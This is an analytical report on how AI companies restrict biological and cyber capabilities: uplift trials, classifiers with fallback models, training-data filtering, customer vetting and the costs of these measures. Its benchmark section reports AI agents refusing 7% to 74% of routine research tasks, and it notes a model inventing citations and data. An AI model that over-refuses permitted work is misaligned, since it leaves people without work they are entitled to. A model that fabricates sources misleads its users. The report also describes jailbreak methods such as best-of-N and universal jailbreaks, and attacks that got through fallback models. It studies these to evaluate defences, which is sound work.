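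The crop exercise was Anthropic's strongest single piece of evidence that Mythos 5 might be able to replace rare experts. Outside graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, and the teams did it in 16 hours. But no team worked without the model, so the time saved is an estimate. Six teams is also a very small sample. If specialist knowledge made no difference, the three generalist teams would take the top two places 20% of the time by chance. They could also have taken those places by chance if specialists had a modest advantage.

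Anthropic also asked specialists in biological defence to red-team the model. They said it made expert research faster and broader, and two biologists rated it as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist or better. The specialists also found that it preferred complicated designs to simpler ones that were more likely to work, invented some citations and data, and often carried on with a plan after noticing a flaw in it. An expert would probably catch many of these mistakes that a novice might miss.

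Anthropic decided to treat Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, which cover help with known weapons. It judged that the model fell short of CB-2, the level at which AI can replace the rare experts needed for new weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought Mythos 5 could probably speed up a well-funded expert team and materially improve its chances of success. In September, it reached the same decision about Mythos 5.1, which was more capable but still below CB-2. Anthropic estimated that the risk from new weapons was low, though higher for Mythos 5 than for any previous model.

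### Why the novice trial doesn't settle the question

The novices in Hong's trial often failed at things a trained biologist can already do, such as handling cells without contaminating them. An AI model that only gives advice can do little to make up for a lack of practical skill. Experts have that skill and are more likely to lack time or knowledge of a neighbouring field. Anthropic's testers said the model saved time and supplied that kind of knowledge. They also found that it gave more help to people who knew more, because those people asked better questions and could spot wrong answers.

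The models have also changed since the trial, when participants mostly asked chatbots for instructions and the chatbots often got genetic sequences wrong. Working with sequences is now among the newest models' strongest skills. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that agents can now operate specialised biological design programs for both experts and non-experts. A person who couldn't have used those programs in 2025 may now be able to have an agent run them.

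But Hong's trial is also a reason to be careful with Anthropic's results. The mid-2025 models had done very well on written biology tests, but this didn't lead to much success in the laboratory. The plans that impressed Anthropic's graders might fail there as well. A better experiment would follow trained biologists as they used current models through months of harmless but difficult laboratory work. It would be expensive and could never include many of the world-leading specialists whose knowledge matters most for CB-2.

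On current evidence, a novice with a mid-2025 chatbot was probably not much more dangerous than a novice with a search engine. An expert team with a late-2026 model could probably work considerably faster, but nobody has publicly measured how much of that speedup carries over to laboratory work.

### Why the restrictions are broad

Anthropic used to block only a narrow range of questions about biological weapons. With Fable 5, it extended the block to most of biology and chemistry because it had become more worried about well-funded groups and because the model was better at real scientific work. A novice trying to make a weapon may ask obviously suspicious questions, but an expert can divide the project into ordinary research tasks and ask for help with each.

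The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the company banned accounts linked to scientists who had got around its regional restrictions and hidden the purpose of their research. In May, one had asked Claude to help write a grant application for experiments on chikungunya, a virus that mosquitoes spread. Such experiments can lead to a vaccine or to a more dangerous virus. Anthropic was unsure what the scientists intended even after investigating, so a classifier that reads one request at a time has little chance of telling.

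In software, Anthropic can let customers look for flaws while blocking them from writing exploits. A similar line is harder to draw in biology, because drug companies design molecules that affect the body, and an attacker may want to do the same. In August, Anthropic unblocked many health and classroom questions, but in September it was still sending research and development queries to its Opus models. On a help page, Anthropic lists virology, toxicology, drug design and molecular design among the affected areas and says it doesn't recommend Fable for professional biology research.

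The fallback protects the public only if the weaker model is much less useful to an attacker. On the binder test, Opus 4.8 was only about four percentage points behind Mythos Preview, so a drug designer switched from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 might have lost little on this task, but so might an attacker. The gap may be larger for other tasks and newer models, and Anthropic also applies its older, narrower weapons filters to Opus. But whenever Anthropic improves Opus so that honest scientists lose less in the switch, it also makes the fallback a weaker safeguard.

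The restrictions also can't stop someone who steals the model. Anthropic believes that a highly capable state that tried hard enough could have a significant chance of getting Mythos 5's biological capabilities without any safeguards.

### Who was affected

At launch, Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards affected fewer than 5% of sessions. Some users were affected more than others, which an average doesn't show. If professional biologists accounted for 1% of sessions and the safeguards interrupted all of those sessions, that would add only one percentage point to the overall rate. In software that people built on the model, the safeguards blocked requests by default instead of having Opus answer them, so an automated analysis could stop partway through.

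Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch", according to Silicon Canals. *When AI safety blocks vaccine research*, a user's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes safeguards interfering with legitimate work and asks whether a model could recognise good intentions.

OpenAI has had similar complaints. *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a post on OpenAI's forum, objects that vetted access favours researchers at selected institutions, while ordinary academics in countries such as Brazil get blanket refusals. These complaints come from individuals, so they can't show how common the problem is. OpenAI initially offered Rosalind only to qualified companies in the United States and later opened it to eligible organisations worldwide. In September, Anthropic was still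 limiting Mythos 5.1 to a set of American organisations under a verification programme for life scientists.

The BioSecBench-Refusal benchmark (Wintermute et al., 2026) tested AI agents on 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks that concealed a biological hazard. Across 16 combinations of model and software, the agents refused 7% to 74% of the routine tasks and 1% to 62% of the hazardous ones. Many refused legitimate work at least as often as the hidden hazards. Most refusals came from company filters that acted before the model began reasoning about the task. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* reports that these filters blocked 40% of the routine tasks given to GPT-5.5, and that Anthropic's Opus models were the strictest. A biologist whose request falls back from Fable to Opus may therefore encounter a second filter.

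The hazardous tasks were meant to look harmless, so a filter that missed them might still catch cruder requests. But expert attackers are the most likely to disguise their work well, and Anthropic cited them as its reason for making the block so broad. These results suggest that the filters of mid-2026 greatly hindered honest scientists, while their protection against sophisticated attackers was much less certain.

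### How biology differs from hacking as a business

Blocking biology probably costs an AI company less today than blocking hacking. Restrictions on hacking interrupt ordinary coding, which is much of what Anthropic sells, whereas few programmers ask about biological viruses. Many academic biologists also pay little or nothing. Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) offers 10,000 scientists a year's subscription, either free or at $15 a month. Even if all of them took the paid version, they would bring in $1.8 million over the year, compared with the $17 billion Anthropic earned in a single quarter. OpenAI's published prices for Rosalind took effect only in October 2026.

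The companies are investing for a much larger market. Space Daily reported that when Anthropic launched Claude for Life Sciences in 2025, its head of biology said the company hoped scientists would use Claude for a significant share of life-science research worldwide. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) cites reports that Anthropic bought the start-up Coefficient Bio for $400 million. *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Anthropic opened its own biology laboratory in September 2026. The companies will therefore probably be more tempted to loosen the restrictions if the models start to produce successful drugs.

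Caution also harms patients when it delays a useful drug. If a drug would save 12,000 lives a year, each month of delay means about 1,000 more deaths. This harm is still nearly as speculative as the danger, since AI hasn't produced an approved drug and nobody is known to have used it to cause a biological catastrophe. The harm from delay will be harder to dismiss if AI-designed drugs succeed in trials.

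The strongest reason to be more careful with biology is that a software update can't undo the harm. A new disease can spread while scientists are still identifying it. Regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccines about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. That was exceptionally fast, and manufacturers then had to produce billions of doses. Defenders also can't find and remove every weakness in the human body in advance, as they try to do with software.

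Unlike a hacker, a biological attacker has to physically make a design before it can do harm. This gives governments a way to reduce the danger without restricting what biologists can ask AI models. GovAI recommends requiring companies that make DNA to screen their orders, and thinks this may hold up better against powerful agents than relying on models to refuse. It still wants AI companies to keep their own safeguards, since screening could also miss a dangerous order.

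## Selling the useful part without the dangerous part

A company can try to keep a dangerous skill away from people who would misuse it by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, using classifiers to catch dangerous requests, or giving the full model only to people it has vetted. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models, has tried removing dangerous material from its training data. Anthropic and OpenAI control access to their best models, so they can also use classifiers and vetting.

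### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Developers train language models on enormous collections of text, some of which would help a person make a weapon. Before training, they can filter out the documents that look dangerous. If this works, the model contains much less information about weapons than it would have otherwise, and about as much on other subjects.

Filtering dangerous material out of training data matters most for open-weight models. Developers usually make a model safer by training it to refuse dangerous requests after it has learned the material. The knowledge is still in the model, so someone who has the weights can often undo the refusals with a little more training. If the material was filtered out, that person would have to teach it to the model.

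In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers filtered dual-use biology out of the training data for small models (6.9 billion parameters), then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on 300 million tokens. They lasted more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. But retraining models this small doesn't take much computing power, so the filter mainly helps against people who lack the right text or don't know how to use it.

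Filtering also works on models that learn from protein sequences instead of words. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that models trained without viral proteins became worse at modelling viral proteins but no worse at modelling others. The effect was stronger in larger models, which is encouraging because a safeguard that weakened as models grew would soon be useless. Some customers would still lose out. Gene-therapy companies, for example, would probably find these models less useful.

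A filtered model can still read a dangerous document if a user supplies one or a search tool finds one. Filtering is also hard to reverse for legitimate customers, because a developer that wants to sell the missing knowledge to a vaccine laboratory has to train a second model.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, which its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as the earlier Kimi K3 model with substantially more post-training. In post-training, a model that has already learned to predict text practises tasks and learns from its scores. Moonshot found that the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws rose steadily as this training continued. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced the rise to security-related content in its general data and to security tasks among the practice problems. Moonshot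 removed both, kept the general coding tasks, and compared the result with a version trained with both left in.

The comparison used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the software's protections switched on. Each model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the software run instructions of its choice. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

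| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

The extra training would have raised the score by about 57 percentage points, and the removal prevented 9.5 of them, or about a sixth. That doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. An attacker could probably make up some of the difference by trying more often. If attempts were independent, six instead of three would raise the score to about 96% with the removal and 99% without it. Real attempts aren't independent, because some tasks are too hard for the model, so the gap would close more slowly.

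Moonshot only wanted to keep an open release from advancing the frontier of hacking skill, and the removal may well have achieved that. The company says K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. But an attack using the second or third best model is just as dangerous to a hospital with unpatched software.

There is a limit to how much hacking skill can be removed from a model that is sold for programming, because so much of hacking is ordinary programming. Moonshot kept the coding tasks that make its model useful to programmers, and removing much more of the hacking skill would probably have removed some of the programming skill too.

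Moonshot also started filtering late. K3.1 Pro builds on Kimi K3, which had already been trained, whereas the *Deep Ignorance* models were never trained on the text that was filtered out. A developer that filtered from the start might do better, though probably still better with biology than with hacking, because a model can rediscover a programming technique by trial and error but can't easily guess a laboratory result that was missing from its training data. Mythos 5's result on the viral-shell test suggests that this advantage may shrink as models get better at reasoning.

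Once the files are public, other people can add skill back. Cognition, an American company that makes coding agents, trained Kimi K3 further on long tasks in several fields, including cybersecurity. *Introducing SWE-2.1* (Cognition, 2026) reports that the new model scored 80.0% on ExploitBench. Cognition's previous model, also based on Kimi K3, had scored 36.1%, and Kimi K3.1 scored 74.7%. The result shows that another company's training can add a great deal of hacking skill to an open-weight model. It doesn't show how easily someone could reverse Moonshot's removal, because Cognition began with the older K3.

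Cognition sells its model with safeguards against the most dangerous uses, but a criminal who trained Kimi K3 in the same way would leave them out. K3's own safeguards didn't stop the unaltered model from attempting exploit development or offensive operations in tests by American and British government institutes, according to NIST, the US standards agency.

### One request through Claude Fable 5

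A company that runs its model on servers it controls can let the model learn the dangerous skill and then check how people use it. Suppose a microbiologist asked Fable 5, in the week it launched, to suggest changes to a viral protein for a vaccine. A classifier trained to detect restricted biology would have flagged her request because it involved modifying a virus, and stopped Fable 5 from responding. Claude Opus 4.8 would have answered instead, and the app would have notified her of the switch.

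Her purpose made little difference, because the classifier was built to flag most biology whether or not it seemed suspicious. Anthropic trains the classifier on examples that its staff produce from a "constitution", a set of rules describing which content to allow and which to restrict. As a safety margin, Anthropic also chooses to block requests that are very likely harmless but close to the restricted area. A wide margin makes it harder for an attacker to get a dangerous request through by making it look slightly more innocent.

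The safeguards covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy Fable's abilities by training another model on its answers. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch, and Anthropic said customers got effectively the same performance as Mythos 5 in the rest. Classifiers are commercially appealing because most customers can use the strongest model without triggering the safeguards.

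The safeguards also have to withstand jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model or its classifiers into allowing a forbidden request. A universal jailbreak is the most worrying kind because it works on many requests. Anthropic paid outsiders to look for one, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours of testing. One of its partners sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about planning cyberattacks, developing exploits and avoiding detection, some disguised with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. Fable 5 complied with none.

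These results are good but not conclusive. The AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak during a brief testing period. Anthropic's own automated attacker had some success on simple tasks when allowed 400 attempts at rephrasing and restarting, though Anthropic had seen no successful jailbreak on more complex and realistic tasks. The company thinks preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible. It aims to make them slow and expensive enough to catch before anyone uses them widely, and it keeps business customers' Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests.

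OpenAI layers several safeguards so that an attacker has to get past all of them. It trains the model to refuse, runs classifiers on top, and looks for abusive accounts afterwards. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its tests of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If refusals were the only safeguard and each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore needs the classifiers to catch many of the requests the model fails to refuse, and it needs to notice accounts that keep trying. For accounts it considers risky, it refuses a wider range of requests and monitors more context.

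The hardest requests to classify are those that look the same whoever sends them. A vaccine researcher and a weapons maker could both send the microbiologist's question word for word, and no training would let a classifier tell them apart from the text alone. Checking a longer history of requests helps catch attackers who split a project into routine-looking steps, but it helps less if they use several accounts or different companies' models.

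### Why most flagged requests are harmless

Even an accurate classifier mostly interrupts honest people if attackers are rare. Suppose a company receives 1,000,000 requests and 100 of them are malicious. Its classifier catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It flags 99 malicious requests and 9,999 harmless ones, so about 99% of the requests it flags are harmless.

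The company therefore can't treat a flag as proof of bad intent. If it banned everyone whose request the classifier flagged, it would ban about a hundred honest customers for every attacker. Checking 10,098 flags by hand, at five minutes each, would take more than 840 hours. Sending a flagged request to an older model inconveniences honest customers much less than a ban or a refusal would, so a high rate of false positives is easier to tolerate.

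Now suppose the company reduces false positives by 60% and still catches 99 of the 100 malicious requests. An 85% reduction would help even more:

| | Harmless requests flagged | Malicious requests stopped | Share of flags that are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 9,999 | 99 | 1.0% |
| 60% fewer false positives | 4,000 | 99 | 2.4% |
| 85% fewer false positives | 1,500 | 99 | 6.2% |

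Cutting false alarms by 60% gives about 6,000 more harmless requests the better model without reducing safety. Most flags are still false alarms, because harmless requests outnumber malicious ones by almost 10,000 to one.

The company could also reduce false positives by making the classifier less sensitive. If that lowered the share of malicious requests it caught from 99% to 95%, five in every 100 would get through instead of one. Customers would notice only that fewer legitimate requests were blocked. A lower false-positive rate is evidence of a better safeguard only if the company also shows what share of malicious requests the classifier still catches.

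In September 2026, Anthropic said that users of Claude Code, its coding product, could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards than from Fable 5's earlier ones. It also said that its biology safeguards triggered 85% less often on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine than they had when Fable 5 launched.

The cyber figure partly reflects Anthropic's decision to let Fable 5.1 look for software flaws. The reduction benefits customers, but some of it came from Anthropic accepting more cyber risk, or concluding that the risk was lower than it had thought, rather than from the classifier getting better at telling attackers from defenders.

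The 85% reduction seems to come more from greater precision. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. It then checked that the new version would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, which is reassuring but much less exact than the 85% figure. The improvement was also in the easiest area. A question about a blood test is rarely close to a question about making a virus more dangerous, so the classifier could learn to allow it without getting much closer to the difficult cases.

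Anthropic's count of false positives also leaves out many harmless requests. Its system card for Fable 5.1 defines false positives as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block". The classifier is meant to block professional virology, so a vaccine researcher's request that falls back to Opus counts as a correct flag. A company could have almost no false positives by this definition and still block every honest virologist's requests.

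Stronger models may also need wider safety margins. Anthropic widened the cyber safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at hacking, though other changes kept its false positives below Fable 5's at launch. Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards were more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5, a less capable model. Each new model may therefore undo some of the company's progress in reducing false positives.

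### The same model under two names

If two people can send the same request for opposite reasons, the company needs to know something about who is sending it. Anthropic therefore sells the same model to everyone as Claude Fable and to vetted customers as Claude Mythos, which has looser safeguards. The company has to train the model only once, and can give a customer access to more of the model's abilities by loosening the safeguards.

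The difference between Mythos and Fable scores also indicates how much performance the safeguards take away. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Anthropic had Opus 4.8 complete cybersecurity tasks that Fable's safeguards flagged, which probably explains most of the five-point gap. The gap was only 0.7 points on a test of scientific research by agents, where Anthropic reported 75.3% for Mythos 5.2 and 74.6% for Fable 5.2.

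Security workers can apply for looser safeguards through the Cyber Verification Program. Since October 2026 it has had three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out:

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming that flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
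| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but longer when demand is high |
| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | 25 | None |

The programme is for customers whose work the classifiers would otherwise interrupt, and everyday security work doesn't require joining. Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude* lists code review, fixing known problems and finding flaws in one's own source code among the uses open to everyone. Every tier bans some activities, including extortion, the mass destruction of data and physical damage.

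Anthropic asks for more proof as the access becomes more dangerous. An independent researcher who wants Defense Access has to show a passport or other photo identification and describe the work, and may have to take a live selfie. A penetration-testing firm that wants Red Team Access has to state that it runs background checks and provide evidence such as a professional accreditation or credit for a recently discovered flaw. A smaller firm without that evidence can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, has two certified testers and can document recent work for a client. Anthropic reviews Specialized Access applications with the US government.

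These rules leave out some capable and honest people. A freelance researcher can get Defense Access quickly but can't apply for permission to develop exploits, however good their record. Two experienced testers who started a firm last month would have to wait, unless the firm already had an accreditation or a credited discovery. People on Claude's free plan can't apply at all. The rules mostly burden small and new businesses, because large companies usually have the certificates and annual reports that Anthropic accepts.

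A separate Life Sciences Verification Program gives biologists access to Mythos with safeguards designed for professional research and development, and leaves all other restrictions in place. Anthropic developed the programme with the US government and had enrolled its first participants by September. Other researchers in biology and chemistry were still limited to Opus-class models, according to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, so a university group could get cheap access to Claude but not to the best model for its own subject.

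OpenAI's equivalent for security work is Daybreak. Morris's *Daybreak Blue and Red Give Defenders New Access to Frontier AI* describes Daybreak Blue as GPT-5.6 Sol with its safeguards adjusted for authorised security work. SiliconANGLE reports that approved customers could use it to scan code, test patches and analyse malware, but not to determine whether a newly discovered flaw was exploitable. OpenAI reserved that for Daybreak Red, which uses a special version of the model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. When OpenAI was preparing to release Astra, it planned to give the advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers before extending them to Daybreak Blue.

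Customers who can't get access to a restricted model can sometimes buy the results from someone who has it. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a programme in which firms such as IBM and Accenture use the models in their own security services. A hospital can hire one of these firms to find and fix flaws, but it doesn't get the model. Anthropic allows similar services with separate approval, provided that staff at the firm providing the service run the model and review the work before handing it over. This separates the useful part from the dangerous part fairly well, because the hospital wants secure software and has little use for the ability to attack other people's. The arrangement suits routine security checks better than open-ended research, where the customer needs to keep asking the model new questions.

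### What vetting cannot detect

Vetting can confirm who a person is and that they have done legitimate work before, but not what they will do next. As an invented example, suppose Anthropic approved 400 organisations for Red Team Access and each filled all 75 places. If one in 10,000 of those 30,000 people wanted to misuse the model, there would be three of them, each with a real employer and a good reason to ask about exploits. Even careful background checks would probably miss some people who have no criminal record and later take a bribe.

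An outsider could also steal an approved customer's access. Anthropic tries to limit this by requiring organisations to use strong login protection and replace their access keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, it will stop accepting long-lived keys even for Defense Access. A thief could still do considerable damage in a few hours with a model that works much faster than a person. Organisations also attest for themselves that they follow many of these controls, and some will probably be less careful than they say.

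Permission is also difficult to check. Anthropic asks internal testing teams to confirm that someone with authority approves each penetration test in advance, but a network address doesn't show the model whether that has happened. In biology, Anthropic investigated the chikungunya request and still didn't learn what the scientists behind it intended. An application form would be unlikely to reveal more.

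Vetting is still useful because it makes malicious requests rarer. If they are a hundred times rarer among vetted customers, a company can allow more borderline work without necessarily letting more attacks through. Vetting also gives the company each customer's name and a record of their activity, which should discourage some insiders and make the others easier to catch. The remaining danger is concentrated in a smaller group with a stronger tool, so the company has to keep monitoring these customers after approving them.

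### Which skills can be separated

Data filtering and classifiers work best when the dangerous knowledge has a recognisable subject and most customers don't need it. Biological weapons knowledge fits fairly well. A developer can filter much of it out of the training data, and a classifier can learn to block questions about it while allowing questions about blood tests and school biology. Professional virology and drug design are hard to separate from dangerous work because both use the same knowledge and often the same words. Selling those skills safely depends mainly on vetting customers, backed by controls outside the model such as screening DNA orders.

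In cybersecurity, removing material from training does little to separate useful capabilities from dangerous ones. A company can instead let customers find flaws without letting them write exploits, or sell them finished patches. This works less well for penetration testers, who need to do exactly what an attacker does.

AI research has no subject that is dangerous in itself. Anthropic's classifiers for frontier model development covered only a few topics, and most research consists of programming, running experiments and reading results. A student making a small model train faster may ask for the same code as a company building a dangerous model. Vetting customers doesn't separate useful work from dangerous work either, because the largest users of AI research capabilities are the AI companies.

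Filtering by topic helps even less with long unattended work. An agent can move a business's accounts to new software over several thousand steps, none of which touches a forbidden topic, and the customer who asked for it may be completely honest. Removing the agent's ability to keep going for hours would remove what the customer is paying for. The AI company can limit the agent's access and monitor its conduct, but it can't sell that ability without the danger that comes with it.

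## What restricting a capability costs a company

A restriction can cost a company money in several ways. When a classifier sends a request to a cheaper model, the company earns less from that request. Customers may leave if they can't get the work they need. A product may launch late because its safeguards aren't ready, and running the safeguards uses computing power. Some safeguards come with conditions that certain buyers can't accept, such as letting the AI company keep a record of everything they type. But a restriction can also bring in money, if customers trust the company more or will pay extra for a model that few others can get.

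Over a year, the cost is:

cost = R × d × q + R × (1 − d × q) × f × (1 − p) + V × w/52 + C + B − T

R is the company's yearly revenue, d is the share of it from customers who depend on restricted work, and q is the fraction of those customers who leave. The variable f is the share of the remaining revenue that comes from work that falls back to another model, and p is that model's price as a fraction of the normal price. V is the yearly revenue of a product that launches w weeks late. C is the cost of extra computing, B is the revenue lost because of unwelcome conditions, and T is the revenue the restriction brings in.

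### A worked example

All the inputs in this example are assumptions, not estimates for a real company. Suppose a model earns $10 billion a year. Customers who supply 8% of that revenue depend on restricted areas such as penetration testing or virology, and a quarter of them leave. Among the customers who stay, 5% of sessions fall back to a model at half the price. The company also delays a launch by four weeks to finish the safeguards on a product worth $6 billion a year. C, B and T are zero for now.

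| Part of the cost | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who leave | $10 billion × 8% × 25% | $200 million |
| Sessions at the lower price | $9.8 billion × 5% × 50% | $245 million |
| Four-week delay | $6 billion × 4/52 | About $460 million |
| Total | | About $905 million |

The total is about 9% of the model's yearly revenue. Roughly half comes from the one-time delay. The other $445 million recurs every year that the restrictions stay the same.

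The next table changes one assumption at a time and gives the resulting cost of that part alone.

| Assumption | Low | As in the example | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent customers who leave | 5%: $40 million | 25%: $200 million | 75%: $600 million |
| Remaining sessions that fall back | 1%: $49 million | 5%: $245 million | 15%: $735 million |
| Length of the delay | 1 week: $115 million | 4 weeks: $460 million | 12 weeks: $1.4 billion |

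The length of the delay affects the cost most, which helps explain why a company might launch with crude safeguards and improve them later. Anthropic said at the launch of Fable 5 that its priority was to release the model safely as soon as it could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". In the example, one more week of delay costs $115 million. Launching on time and narrowing the safeguards after 12 weeks would cost the same if an extra 10% of sessions fell back during those weeks.

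The share of sessions that fall back probably understates the share of revenue affected, because long agent tasks earn more and trigger more interventions. A company could truthfully report that 5% of sessions fall back even if those sessions supply 15% of its revenue.

Other adjustments reduce the cost. The cheaper model also costs less to run, so the company loses less profit than revenue. Some customers waiting for a delayed product keep paying for the company's older models. If a third of the $6 billion would have come from customers switching from those models, the four-week delay costs about $310 million instead of $460 million.

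A company that is short of computing power loses even less, because it can sell a departing customer's capacity to someone else. Anthropic seems to have been in this position in June. It expected very high demand for Fable 5 and planned to remove the model from subscription plans after two weeks, then restore it when it had enough capacity.

The computing cost of safeguards is harder to estimate because OpenAI gave no figure for monitoring Astra. If the company in the example spent $5 billion a year on computing and safeguards added 2% to that, C would be $100 million.

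### What the benchmark gap shows

The best public measurement of a restriction's effect covers product quality, not revenue. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, a gap Anthropic attributed to its cyber safeguards. But paddo (2026) points out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that the test's 66 tasks come from fields such as physics simulation, formal proofs and computational biology, and that none is about cybersecurity. So the gap seems to come mainly from false positives, in which the safeguards sent harmless work to the older Opus 4.8.

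Each score has a standard error of about two points, which paddo considers small enough to show that the five-point gap is real. But if the errors are independent, the gap has a standard error of about 2.8 points and a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to almost 11 points. The true uncertainty may be smaller because both versions attempted the same tasks. Anthropic could also see which tasks its safeguards had interrupted. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that the safeguards lowered the score, but the size of the drop is uncertain.

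The gap also doesn't reveal how often the safeguards intervened, because it depends on how well Opus 4.8 did the flagged tasks:

gap = share of tasks flagged × (Mythos's success rate on them − Opus's success rate on them)

If Mythos would have solved 60% of the flagged tasks and Opus solved 40%, the safeguards intervened on about a quarter of all tasks. If Opus solved none of them, the safeguards intervened on about 8.5%. Both figures are higher than the 5% of sessions that Anthropic gave as an upper limit for Fable 5 at launch. A higher rate is plausible because the tasks are longer and more technical than most conversations.

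The gap also can't be converted directly into lost sales. Even with its safeguards, Fable 5.1 scored higher than Anthropic's Opus 5 (52.3%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (37.3%), so a customer choosing among the three on this test alone would still have bought Fable 5.1. But the same five points could lose Anthropic many customers if a rival's model scored 58%. Anthropic also described the safeguards that intervened as "earlier" and "less precise", so newer ones may lower the score less.

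Fallback can make the product less secure as well as less capable. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, attacked Fable 5.1 with its normal safeguards on. In one of these tests, according to paddo, 64% of requests fell back to another model, and every successful attack came through a fallback model's response rather than one of Fable 5.1's own 2,826 responses. The classifier sends the requests that look most dangerous to a model with weaker defences against hidden instructions. A safeguard against catastrophic misuse can therefore leave ordinary customers slightly more exposed to everyday attacks.

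### The 30-day data-retention rule

When Anthropic released Fable 5, it began keeping business customers' prompts and the model's answers for 30 days. Consumers noticed no change, because Anthropic already kept their conversations for safety. The rule affected organisations with zero-data-retention agreements, under which Anthropic had not stored their prompts or answers. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* told buyers that the rule overrode those agreements.

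A system that checks each request separately and then deletes it will miss some attacks. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. Each version may look odd but harmless, and the pattern is obvious only when someone sees them together. Anthropic also wanted to detect criminals using a customer's stolen login details, which requires a record of what that customer normally does.

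Anthropic's staff could read a stored conversation only if a safety system had flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer had asked them to. Only a small group of approved reviewers had this access. They used software that stopped them from copying anything, and a log recorded each time they looked. Anthropic said it would not train models on the stored data.

These protections didn't solve the problem for many banks, hospitals and law firms. Some operate under rules that don't allow an Anthropic reviewer to read privileged legal documents, drug-safety reports or unpublished financial information. A company that lets a new supplier store its data may also have to notify all its customers and change their contracts. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported that some regulated businesses couldn't adopt the models at all, and that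 Microsoft restricted their use inside the company.

Suppose that, in the worked example, customers with zero-retention agreements would have spent $2 billion a year on the new model, but the rule keeps them on an older model at half the price for 12 weeks. The company loses about $230 million, almost as much as a year of fallback costs in the example. The loss is larger if some of these customers move to a rival instead.

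In August, OpenAI announced a system for monitoring its frontier models without keeping customers' prompts. On 1 September, Anthropic announced that Enterprise Frontier Safeguards would replace the rule it had introduced 12 weeks earlier. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) says the company designed the replacement with more than 100 customers and consulted every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system.

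Under the new system, customers can store the records in their own cloud accounts and control the encryption keys. Anthropic's software searches recent activity for signs of serious misuse, such as stolen passwords or attempts to develop cyberattacks. It sends any warning to the customer, whose staff decide what to do. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but the customer pays its cloud provider for storage. The system had reached public beta by 25 November (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*).

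The replacement keeps most of the protection against an outsider who steals a customer's login, since the customer also wants to catch the thief. It probably protects less well against a customer who is the attacker, or whose reviewer is involved in the attack, because the warning goes to them first. Until the system was ready, Anthropic also accepted weaker monitoring by letting eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with no data retention, even though it had argued that checking each interaction separately and then discarding the data was insufficient.

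Customers therefore forced a change to a safety measure within one summer. The outcome also suggests that some of the cost was temporary, because most of the objections were about who held the data rather than the monitoring, and Anthropic could address them with better engineering. Better engineering can't resolve objections to the restriction itself, such as a penetration tester's complaint that the model won't write an exploit.

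### The June 2026 suspension

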